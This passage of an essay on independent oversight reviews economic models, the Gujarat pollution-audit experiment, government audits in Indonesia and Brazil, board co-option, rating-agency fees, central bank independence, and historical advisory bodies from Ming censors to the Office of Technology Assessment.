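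The remedy in these models depends on a principal who can outbid the agent. The principal need not be an owner. In *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies*, Wu (2010) restates Tirole's set-up and includes anyone the agent's activity affects. But the people who will live in the building can't offer the inspector a contract, so they can't reward her for reporting the builder. If the builder chooses and pays her himself, he doesn't need a secret payment, because her ordinary fee and the prospect of more work legally serve the same purpose.

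### Where the models disagree about independence

Hermalin and Weisbach give a reason to worry about friendly boards, and Tirole gives a reason to keep supervisors beyond the influence of the people they supervise. But Adams and Ferreira show that owners can gain from a friendly board, and cheap-talk models support the case for friendliness more strongly than one might expect.

If the railway's former engineers take over the safety board and share the company's wish for an extra 15 km/h, the company no longer has a reason to mislead them. They learn the exact safe speed and set the limit 15 km/h too high every time. The independent board, which hears only three vague messages, typically misses by 38 km/h. Passengers who care only about the average squared error therefore do better with the captured board, until the company wants about 87 km/h too much. At that point, an independent board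 that guesses blindly does just as well.

The result assumes that a limit set too high is no worse than one set too low by the same amount. If trains that go too fast kill people and trains that go too slowly make them late, passengers may prefer an uninformed board that sets low limits.

This result also depends on the company being the board's only source of information. If the board can test the train itself, an independent board sets the limit exactly right, while a captured one still sets it 15 km/h too high. Adams and Ferreira's result depends on the same assumption. In the table above, the owners would do best, at 4.8, with a strict board that could get the information without the chief executive's help. Tirole's supervisor finds evidence for herself, and Hermalin and Weisbach's directors judge the chief executive by results they can see, so in those models an overseer can be independent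 without losing its main source of information.

Real overseers usually have some information of each kind. An auditor can count the stock in a warehouse but has to ask the managers what they expect to sell it for. Independence should therefore help the auditor more with the count than with the forecast.

Owners can also split advising and monitoring between two boards, as companies in several European countries do with a management board and a supervisory board. Adams and Ferreira argue that a chief executive can then speak freely to his advisers because they don't also monitor him, so making the monitors more independent does no harm. They don't recommend two boards for every company, because in their model a single board more often reaches the best possible outcome for shareholders.

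Giving a strict overseer its own access to information seems better when the main aim is to prevent harm. But a patron can obstruct that access, as US agencies did with their inspectors general.

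## Experiments on auditors paid by those they audit

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, which gave the auditors a reason to please them even without a bribe. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this arrangement for some of the factories. Because the researchers picked those factories at random, the others give a good estimate of what would have happened without the change. Dahl's measure of power requires that estimate, and historians usually have to guess it.

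### How plants bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year, because government inspections were failing to enforce the pollution limits. Each plant of the type studied hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

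The system had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

But plants still paid their auditors, and both groups told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The plants that reported their payments had paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Factory owners asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator never followed them up, but they lost.

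### What changed when plants lost control of their auditors

The study covered 473 plants in Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 233 of them had a new audit system and 240 kept the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant's | Random |
| Fee per audit | Negotiated with the plant, 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees from a central pool |
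| Re-checks | None | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places as the auditor, typically ten days later. They also re-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare the two systems. In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

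Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit, when only 19% were. A made-up reading in that range lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

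The new system reduced these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. These firms reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system. The improvement was less certain when Duflo and colleagues compared the firms' readings with the re-checks, because they had far fewer readings to compare.

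About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, a research network to which the experimenters belong, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings almost halves the effect, to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

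### What the experiment can't separate

All the changes applied to every plant in the new system, and the sample was too small to test each change separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors, and how much came from better pay or re-checks.

Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor still gains from a reputation for leniency, and occasional re-checks may not outweigh that gain. If nobody re-checks the readings, an auditor can take both the higher fee and a secret payment. If auditors were assigned at random but paid the old price, they could not afford to do the tests.

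The evidence on the separate parts of the new system is weaker. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. But every plant in the new system got this change at the same time, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how reported pollution would have changed without it. The risk of a re-check may also have improved accuracy on its own, because auditors in the old system became more accurate after the colleges re-checked one of their plants.

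Under the new system, auditors depended on the researchers and the regulator for work and money, and both wanted accurate readings. This is close to Tirole's remedy for collusion, in which someone who wants the truth gives the supervisor enough incentive to report it. A central pool controlled by the factory owners' association would also have ended each auditor's dependence on the plant it audited, but auditors would then have had reason to please the industry as a whole.

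A good reputation is a less reliable remedy. In a companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that some Gujarat auditors did good work and that their clients received fewer costly penalties. They suggest that these auditors stayed in business by using their reputation to protect selected clients from the regulator, although the evidence is only broadly consistent with this.

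### Why the regulator's power to punish mattered

An honest report gives a plant a reason to clean up only if the expected penalty exceeds the cost of cleaning up. Gujarat's regulator could impose serious penalties, and in the year before the experiment it had water or electricity cut off at about 10% of the plants. It reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, and those plants responded to the reform. Pollution fell sharply among the dirtiest fifth of readings but hardly changed among the cleanest three quarters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

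The researchers also tested extra government inspections on a larger group of plants. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an earlier report on the project, gives preliminary results. Plants in the inspection group had 3.1 inspections a year instead of 1.4, and the regulator cited them for violations more than twice as often. But it did not cut off their water or electricity more often, and their pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The researchers attribute this to the several steps between an inspection and a real penalty. They add that the regulator may already have known which plants were the worst polluters, in which case it would have learned little from extra visits.

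Plants could also avoid the auditors altogether. Each year about 30% of plants in the new system filed no audit report, a similar share to the old system. These plants often went unpunished, and improving auditors has no effect on plants that can safely skip the audit.

Duflo and colleagues roughly estimated that the new system's proper audits and re-checks cost only an extra $580 per plant per year. They valued the reduction in pollution at about $7,300 per plant, but considered that figure too uncertain to establish a net benefit. In 2015 Gujarat required auditors to be assigned at random across the state, using software that prevents both auditors and officials from influencing who audits whom. J-PAL describes the new rules but gives no figures on how accurate audits have been under them.

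### Government audits in Indonesia and Brazil

In two large studies of local corruption, the officials under audit neither chose nor paid the government auditors. The studies can't show the effect of changing who pays an auditor, but they do show how much an outside audit can achieve.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. He measured missing money as the gap between a road's official cost and independent engineers' estimate of its actual cost. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced the missing money by eight percentage points, or roughly $800 for a road with an official cost of $10,000.

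Olken also tried to get more villagers to monitor the projects, which had little effect on average. But Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that villagers' involvement greatly reduced missing money where there was no government audit and had no effect where there was one. They argue that people put less effort into watching officials when a credible auditor is already doing it. If so, a new overseer may add less than it appears to, because it partly replaces scrutiny that other people were providing for free.

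Brazil used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* counts 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so some were audited more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) used the repeat audits to compare municipalities that had been audited before with those that hadn't. It found that an earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action 20% more likely.

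This 8% reduction is much smaller than Olken's reduction of eight percentage points. If officials steal 25% of a budget, an 8% reduction leaves them stealing 23%, while a reduction of eight percentage points leaves them stealing 17%. The studies also tested different threats of audit. The officials in Olken's study were certain to be audited on the road they were building, while those in Brazil had already been audited and faced only a chance of another audit.

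As in Gujarat, penalties seem to explain much of the effect. Avis and colleagues used a model of politicians' choices and estimated that audits reduced corruption mostly by making politicians more afraid of consequences other than losing votes. But Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that senior officials in Brazil kept their jobs even after auditors uncovered strong evidence of corruption. Those auditors were highly independent. The state recruited them on merit and sent them to a municipality for only two weeks, which left little time for anyone to win them over.

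### When overseers believe their own biased judgement

Many of Gujarat's auditors probably knew that their reports were false, since a firm that finds violations at one plant and overlooks them at another is unlikely to be making an honest mistake. Other overseers may be biased without realising it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this moral seduction and argue that professionals often don't know how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

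In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) compared the public statements of people who had a conflict of interest with their private judgements. Affiliation with someone who had a stake in the answer easily swayed participants' judgements. Their private judgements were biased too, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Moore and colleagues conclude that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

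Threats and bonuses work best on an auditor who knows the right answer and is hiding it. An auditor who sincerely believes that her client's optimistic figures are reasonable may see nothing to correct. Having someone else assign and pay her could help with both deliberate and sincere bias by preventing her from becoming attached to the client. It is hard to say how large sincere bias is outside the laboratory, because a professional may have a much closer tie to a client than a participant has to a stranger, but she could also lose her licence.

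### Disclosing a conflict can make advice worse

If nobody can remove a conflict of interest, the obvious alternative is to disclose it, which is cheap and seems harmless. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosing a conflict of interest can do harm. They asked people to guess the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were higher. Guessers who were told this didn't discount the advice enough. Disclosure also made some advisers exaggerate more, partly to offset the discount they expected and partly because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

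Disclosing a conflict of interest makes a client's estimate more accurate only if the client's discount grows by more than the adviser's exaggeration. In an invented example, a jar holds $20. An adviser with a hidden conflict says it holds $24, and the client believes her. When she has to disclose the conflict, she says $29. The client subtracts $3 for bias and guesses $26, which is further from the truth than before. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported follow-up experiments on both of the advisers' motives.

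Later researchers disagree about how general the result is. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm in some experiments. But they argue that disclosure tends to succeed in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A patient whose doctor discloses a payment from a drug company has no such evidence of deceit, and the doctor may sincerely believe in the drug.

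Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. In Gujarat, by contrast, competition between auditors rewarded leniency. The results probably differ because competition can discipline an adviser whose client suffers from bad advice, but in Gujarat the plants chose the auditors, while false reports harmed the regulator and the public. Disclosure would have done little there, since the regulator already knew who paid the auditors and distrusted their reports.

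### From pollution readings to disputed risks

J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* suggests that adapted versions of the Gujarat reforms would probably work in other audit markets. In many of these, including credit rating, companies pay their own examiners. Duflo and colleagues, however, warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. Their caution seems right, especially where nobody can measure what the overseer is judging.

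Re-checks and pay for accuracy both need a right answer to compare the auditor's report with. In Gujarat, a second team could put the same instrument in the same chimney within days and compare the result with a legal limit, and Olken's engineers could estimate the cost of a finished road. There is no comparable way to check an estimate of the chance that a new kind of reactor will fail, or that an AI lab's next system will be dangerous. If a regulator instead paid two experts for agreeing with each other, each would do best by giving the conventional opinion, even if she had noticed something the other had missed.

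Random assignment and central payment can work without a known correct answer to check auditors' reports against, so they are easier to use in other fields. But they need enough interchangeable experts and an authority willing to assign them. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms doing standard tests. If only three teams understand a technology and all of them hope to work for the company that makes it, choosing one at random does little to reduce its dependence on that company.

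India's environmental impact assessments are a closer parallel to assessments of disputed risks than the pollution audits are. A developer proposing a large mine or power station must submit a forecast of the damage it will do, and hires the consultant who writes it. According to Duflo and colleagues, these reports are "invariably clean". The researchers suggest that the environment ministry could assign the consultants, as their experiment did with Gujarat's auditors. This would give consultants less reason to please developers, but they would still rely on the developer for the plans, and nobody could check their forecasts by taking samples from a project that hadn't been built. A prediction of serious damage would also give the ministry a weaker basis for refusing permission than a reading above a legal limit, because the developer could find another expert who disagreed.

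## Statistical studies of company boards, rating agencies and central banks

Economists can't run an experiment like Gujarat's on company boards or central banks, so they compare hundreds of companies or dozens of countries to see whether those with more independent overseers behave differently. The main difficulty is that the patrons usually chose how independent their overseers would be.

### Outside directors and failing chief executives

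An outside director sits on a company's board but doesn't work for the company, and an independent director also has no other close tie to it. If such directors monitor more strictly, they should be quicker to dismiss a chief executive who fails. In *Outside directors and CEO turnover*, Weisbach (1988) found that chief executives of US companies were more likely to leave after poor results when outsiders dominated the board than when insiders did.

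Dismissing a chief executive is about as clear a constraint as a board can impose, but it is only one kind of decision. *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998; final version 2002) found that large US companies with more independent boards did no better in the long term than the rest. This can be true even if independent boards replace failing chief executives sooner. Profits might not rise because the successors are no better, or because independent directors know less about the business and give worse advice.

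Profit is also an odd test of whether a board constrains a company. If directors stopped the company from selling a profitable product that harmed people, the data would show worse performance.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Suppose independent directors raise a company's return on assets by one percentage point. Healthy companies earn 10% and see no reason to change their boards. Troubled companies earn 5% and, under pressure from investors, appoint independent directors, which raises their return to 6%. A researcher who compares the two groups will find that companies with independent boards earn four points less, and may conclude that the directors lowered returns.

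Bhagat and Black found that companies with low profits tend to make their boards more independent. This seems to fit Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model, in which success leads to boards that are friendlier to the CEO.

*Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2013) found that more independent boards were correlated with worse operating performance before 2002 and with better performance afterwards. US stock exchanges began to require independent boards around then, so the companies with such boards no longer had all chosen them. This could explain the reversal, but other corporate governance rules changed at the same time.

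### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

An independent director may still owe her seat to the person she oversees. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, counted a director as co-opted if she joined the board after the chief executive took office:

co-option = co-opted directors / all directors

The data cover companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US companies, from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were independent, but 47% were co-opted. During a chief executive's time in office, new directors gradually replaced the ones who had hired him, but the share who were officially independent stayed at about 69%, so a shareholder who checked only that share would not have noticed the change.

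Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between companies. When co-option rose by 32 percentage points, or about three directors on an average board, the link between poor share returns and the chief executive's dismissal weakened by almost two thirds, and it nearly vanished when every director was co-opted. The same rise in co-option went with 7% more pay for the chief executive, about $345,000 a year, and 3% more capital investment. Higher risk doesn't explain the extra pay, because the chief executive's wealth was, if anything, less closely tied to the share price.

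The official measure of board independence predicted little about monitoring or chief executive pay. Independent directors who joined after the chief executive were associated with weak monitoring, while those already on the board were associated with closer monitoring and lower chief executive pay.

The figures on dismissals are less reliable than those on pay. Companies often describe a dismissal as a resignation, so Coles and colleagues counted every chief executive's departure before the age of 60 as forced, which would include people who left for a better job. Their result is also about how closely departures follow share returns, not how common departures are. In the same estimates, departures before 60 were more frequent when co-option was high, probably because co-option increases over a chief executive's term and peaks near its end.

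Some researchers see advantages in a sympathetic board. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, includes the argument that a weaker link between pay and performance encourages innovation, because chief executives are more willing to experiment when failure won't reduce their pay. More recent evidence is less favourable. Miah (2025) links co-opted boards to higher pay, poor financial performance and more anti-takeover provisions, which make it harder for an outside buyer to acquire a company and replace its managers. If co-option causes those provisions, it also protects the chief executive from being removed by a buyer.

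### When new rules changed the boards

In 2002, the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ adopted rules requiring listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Some companies already complied, and others had to change their boards. Because the rules forced these changes, researchers could worry less that a company's own performance had caused them.

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used these changes and found that adding outside directors improved performance at companies that were easy to learn about and worsened it at companies that were hard to learn about. They judged this difficulty partly by how many financial analysts followed a company and how accurately those analysts forecast its earnings. In their working paper, they explain that poorly informed directors may push a company down unprofitable paths.

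A new director of a supermarket chain can read its sales figures and visit its shops, but a new director of a drug developer may have to ask the managers whether a molecule is promising. The result fits the models in which independence works best when overseers don't rely on the patron for information. It could also explain why Bhagat and Black found no overall benefit, since gains at some companies would offset losses at others.

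Coles and colleagues used the same rules for a second test. Companies that did not meet the rules typically added independent directors, who therefore joined after the chief executive. As a result, a reform meant to make boards stricter made some of them more co-opted. In this test, co-option still clearly raised pay, but its effect on dismissals was only marginally significant and its effect on investment could have been due to chance.

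Some companies complied with the new rules without replacing any directors, because a former employee could count as independent three years after leaving the company. Bowen and Taillard (2025) therefore distinguish companies that had to replace directors from those that could reclassify existing ones. The official share of independent directors rises in both groups, but only replacement changes who oversees the chief executive. *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?*, a summary of research with the same design, calls clean evidence on the average effect of such rules "limited and contested".

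### When borrowers began to pay for their ratings

Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the grades, but the large agencies switched to charging the borrowers, known as issuers. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the gap between the two dates to study bonds issued from 1971 to 1978.

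While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The comparison with Moody's helps rule out the explanation that bonds had become safer, because that should have raised both agencies' ratings.

The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the increase lowered the interest rate on a typical bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. Investors apparently largely trusted the higher ratings, although the new fees were publicly known.

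In the 2012 version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues found higher S&P ratings only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, which they identified by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. Something else might have changed at S&P in 1974, such as its staff or methods, but a general change in methods would not obviously favour those bonds.

The study can't show whose ratings were more accurate, because its benchmark is another agency with its own conflict of interest. S&P might have been too harsh when investors paid. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that participants' ratings leaned towards their investor client's position, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Charging investors instead of issuers may therefore replace one bias with another.

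### Central banks that are independent only on paper

A government that controls its central bank can make the bank create money and lend it to the treasury. This pays for popular spending now but raises prices later, and an independent central bank can refuse to do it.

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, read the central bank laws of up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. They scored 16 legal features from 0 to 1. For example, a governor's term of more than eight years scored 1, a five-year term 0.5 and a term under four years 0. In their combined index, limits on lending to the government counted for 50%, the governor's appointment and job security for 20%, control of monetary policy for 15%, and the priority of stable prices for 15%. They chose these weights by judgement, but equal weights gave similar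 results. *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence* (2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper, uses a survey to set weights.

Central bank governors can have less job security in practice than they have in law. Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but by tradition he offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed, and governors lasted about a year on average. Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often each country changed its governor. The table shows some of their figures for the 1980s, with inflation converted from logarithms to ordinary yearly rates.

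| Country | Legal independence (0 to 1) | Changes of governor per year | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.1 | 3% |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.0 | 318% |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Belgium | 0.17 | 0.2 | 5% |

Argentina's central bank had more than twice the legal independence of Japan's. Across the countries studied, the correlation between legal independence and governor turnover was close to zero. Central banks in rich and developing countries had almost the same median score for legal independence, but more than half of the developing countries changed governors more often than any rich country did.

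Turnover is an imperfect measure too, because a governor who always obeys may keep his job for decades. Iceland changed its governor only once in 29 years but had the highest inflation of the industrial countries.

### Does independence lower inflation?

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 mostly rich countries and found that those with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. They found little sign that political control affected growth or unemployment, so independence seemed to stabilize prices without obviously harming growth or employment. Their graph of independence against average inflation from 1955 to 1988 became a textbook illustration, as in Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*.

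In rich countries, the estimates by Cukierman and colleagues imply that moving from Norway's legal independence score of 0.17 to West Germany's 0.69 was associated with inflation about three percentage points lower. The limits on lending accounted for this result, while the rules on the governor's job made no significant difference. In developing countries, the legal score did not predict inflation, but the turnover of governors strongly did. If a country with 10% inflation had one extra change of governor every five years, its expected inflation would be about 17%.

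This fits the theory of credible limits, since a legal right to refuse a loan does little to constrain a government that can easily replace the governor who refuses.

But the link between central bank independence and low inflation doesn't prove that independence lowers inflation. Voters who hate inflation may elect governments that both avoid it and give the central bank more independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists this among the main objections to the studies. A government can also want low inflation without pressure from an independent bank. Japan's finance ministry had strong influence over the central bank but was itself unusually opposed to inflation. If West German governments were similarly opposed to inflation, their central bank's independence may have constrained them very little.

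Inflation may also weaken the central bank. Cukierman and colleagues found that frequent changes of governor in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, and that high inflation predicted more frequent changes of governor. They suggest that people partly blame the bank for rising prices, which reduces its authority over the treasury.

Legal reforms offer a better test, because researchers can compare a country before and after. Romelli, in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, describes five decades of reforms that mostly gave central banks more independence. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, argue that such reforms do little where politicians can ignore the new law, or where politicians already face strong limits, because policy there was not very bad to begin with. Inflation fell most in countries between these extremes,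 though governments there tended to spend more afterwards, possibly to get around the new limit. This comparison still can't prove that the reforms lowered inflation, since a country may reform its central bank just when the public has lost patience with inflation.

### Rare crises and restraint in advance

These methods work best for events that happen often. Coles and colleagues had about 19,000 yearly observations of companies, which is plenty for studying pay. But if weak boards allowed one disaster in every 1,000 company-years and strong boards allowed half as many, a sample split evenly between them would include nine or ten disasters under weak boards and about five under strong ones. A difference that small could easily arise by chance, so the data might not reveal the strong boards' effect.

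Standard statistical precautions also reduce the influence of extreme cases. Coles and colleagues capped the highest and lowest 1% of values. Cukierman and colleagues converted inflation to a scale on which 100% a year counts as 0.5 and 1,000% as 0.91, so a rise from 100% to 1,000% counts for less than a rise from zero to 100%. Both choices are sensible for estimating an ordinary relationship, since a few extreme values could otherwise determine the result, but those values matter most to someone who wants an overseer mainly to prevent catastrophes.

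Restraint in advance is even harder to measure, and a study of dismissals would miss it. Cukierman and colleagues faced a similar problem when they asked specialists how conflicts between governments and central banks ended. A bank scored 1 if it had clearly won some conflicts, 0 if the government always won and 0.5 in all other cases. A bank so strong that its government never dared to start a conflict would therefore score 0.5, less than a bank that had clearly won some.

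Inflation is a better measure in this respect, because prices stay lower whether the bank refuses a loan or the government never asks for one. But the inflation rate can't show why the government didn't ask. Minutes and private letters from before the decision sometimes show whether it feared a refusal or didn't want the money.

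## Historical cases of advisers and watchdogs who could be dismissed

A popular explanation for the end of many advisory bodies is that their patrons punished them for being candid. Historical records can help test this. If it is right, the punishment should come shortly after the unwelcome advice, and patrons should spare similar bodies that stayed quiet.

### The censors of Ming China

The Ming emperors, who ruled China from 1368 to 1644, employed officials whose duties included criticising the emperor (Charles Hucker, *The Censorial System of Ming China*, 1966). The largest body, the Censorate, had about 110 investigating censors, most of them junior in rank. They investigated government misconduct and could write to the emperor about officials' crimes or his own failings. The emperor appointed them, decided whether to act on what they wrote, and could have them flogged or executed. Their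 main protection was the Confucian ideal that a good ruler listens to criticism, so an emperor who killed a critic damaged his own reputation and made the critic famous.

Hai Rui, the best-known critic of a Ming emperor, was a minor official at the Ministry of Revenue, not a censor, when he wrote to the Jiajing emperor in the winter of 1565–66. He accused the emperor of neglecting government in his search for immortality, and told him that his subjects had long thought him wrong. According to tradition, Hai bought his own coffin first. The emperor imprisoned him but never ordered his execution, and the next emperor freed him in 1567.

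Hai's letter did not change the emperor's conduct. After the emperor died, ministers issued an edict in his name that ended his Daoist rituals and restored officials he had punished for criticism. Hai would have approved of these changes, but they owed little to his letter, because the ministers could make them only once the emperor was dead.

### The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb

Congress created the General Advisory Committee in 1946 to advise the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of US nuclear weapons. The president appointed the committee's nine members. Its first chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The committee had great influence because few other people understood the subject. But it could only advise, and secrecy laws stopped it from publishing its advice.

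After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the commission asked the committee whether the United States should start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. The eight members who met at the end of October all advised against it, although they thought a concerted effort would probably succeed within five years. Six of them warned that the bomb could become a weapon of genocide, and the other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it evil in any light. The same report recommended producing more material for ordinary atomic bombs, so the committee did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

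The commissioners sided with the committee by three votes to two, but the decision was President Truman's. On 31 January 1950 he met for about seven minutes with the three senior officials he had asked to study the question. Truman asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb, heard that they could, and approved the work.

The committee had therefore delayed the decision by about three months at most. That delay probably made little practical difference, because nobody had a workable design until Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one in early 1951. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed a nuclear weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have followed the committee's advice. He may have been right, but the committee did not constrain the president, who was free to reject its advice and did.

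Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 and remained a consultant, a job that required a security clearance. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953, and in June 1954 it voted four to one against restoring it, a day before his contract was due to end. The charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, so the case against him was openly based in part on his candour.

But candour alone can't explain why Oppenheimer lost his clearance. He lost it more than four years after giving the advice, under a different president. Rabi had condemned the bomb in stronger terms, yet he succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman and kept his clearance. Oppenheimer also had former Communist associates, and had lied to security officers during the war about an approach on behalf of the Soviets. The commission's majority cited his associations and character, and said it was not punishing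 his opinions. Its chairman by then was Lewis Strauss, who had wanted the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and disliked Oppenheimer personally. Most likely, Oppenheimer's advice made him powerful enemies and his past gave them a way to remove him. In 2022 the US energy secretary vacated the 1954 decision because the process had been flawed.

### Two science bodies that lost their patrons

President Eisenhower brought the President's Science Advisory Committee into the White House in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Its members were mostly university and industry scientists who served part-time, so they didn't depend on the president for their income. But no statute protected the committee, so the president could abolish it at any time.

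The committee's members clashed with President Nixon over two expensive projects: a supersonic passenger plane and Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles. In 1969, Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist and committee member, led a panel that advised the government to stop funding the plane. The White House kept its report secret. Garwin then testified against the plane in Congress as a private expert, using public information. Several past and present advisers also opposed Safeguard in public. Safeguard survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969, but Congress ended funding for the plane in March 1971.

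Nixon abolished the committee in early 1973, and many scientists blamed its members' dissent. The timing only loosely supports that explanation, because Congress had rejected the plane nearly two years earlier, but Nixon had just won re-election and may have waited until abolition would do him less political harm. His reorganisation also closed the White House offices for emergency planning and space policy, which had caused him no comparable trouble, so he was not only removing critics. The committee had also become less useful to him, since Henry Kissinger's National Security Council staff now handled much of the work on nuclear arms. Dissent probably made the committee easier to give up, but a president who wanted a smaller White House might have closed it anyway. In 1976 Congress created a new White House science office by law, so a president can't abolish it alone.

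The Office of Technology Assessment worked for Congress instead of the president. Congress created it in 1972, partly because it didn't want to rely on the White House for technical advice. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work. The office published hundreds of reports, including some in the 1980s that cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield and angered the plan's supporters.

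Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, after Republicans had won control of both houses. The missile reports were about a decade old by then, which is a long delay if they were the cause. The new majority had promised to cut the cost of Congress itself, and it also cut House committee staff by a third and reduced the budget of Congress's auditors. Critics also complained that the office's studies often arrived after the votes they were meant to inform. Resentment over old reports may still have influenced the choice, since closing the office saved only about $20 million a year. Some Republicans defended the office, and one of them, Representative Amo Houghton, persuaded the House to vote for money to keep it open, but the final budget left that money out.

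The office's closure suggests that a patron may abolish an adviser without any serious clash. Few voters knew the office existed, and members of Congress could get technical advice from lobbyists, universities and other agencies, so they lost very little by abolishing it. In the compliance condition, R was so low that even a small saving outweighed it. The law that created the office remains in force but has no effect without funding.

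### The inspectors general and the missing notice

The US inspectors general had a legal protection that these advisers lacked. The president had to give Congress 30 days' notice before dismissing one. Law & Crime reported that Trump gave no reason beyond a loss of confidence when he dismissed inspectors general in his first term. In response, Congress added a requirement in 2022 for "detailed and case-specific reasons". The president could still dismiss any inspector general, but the rule was meant to make dismissals politically harder by giving Congress the time and the facts to object.

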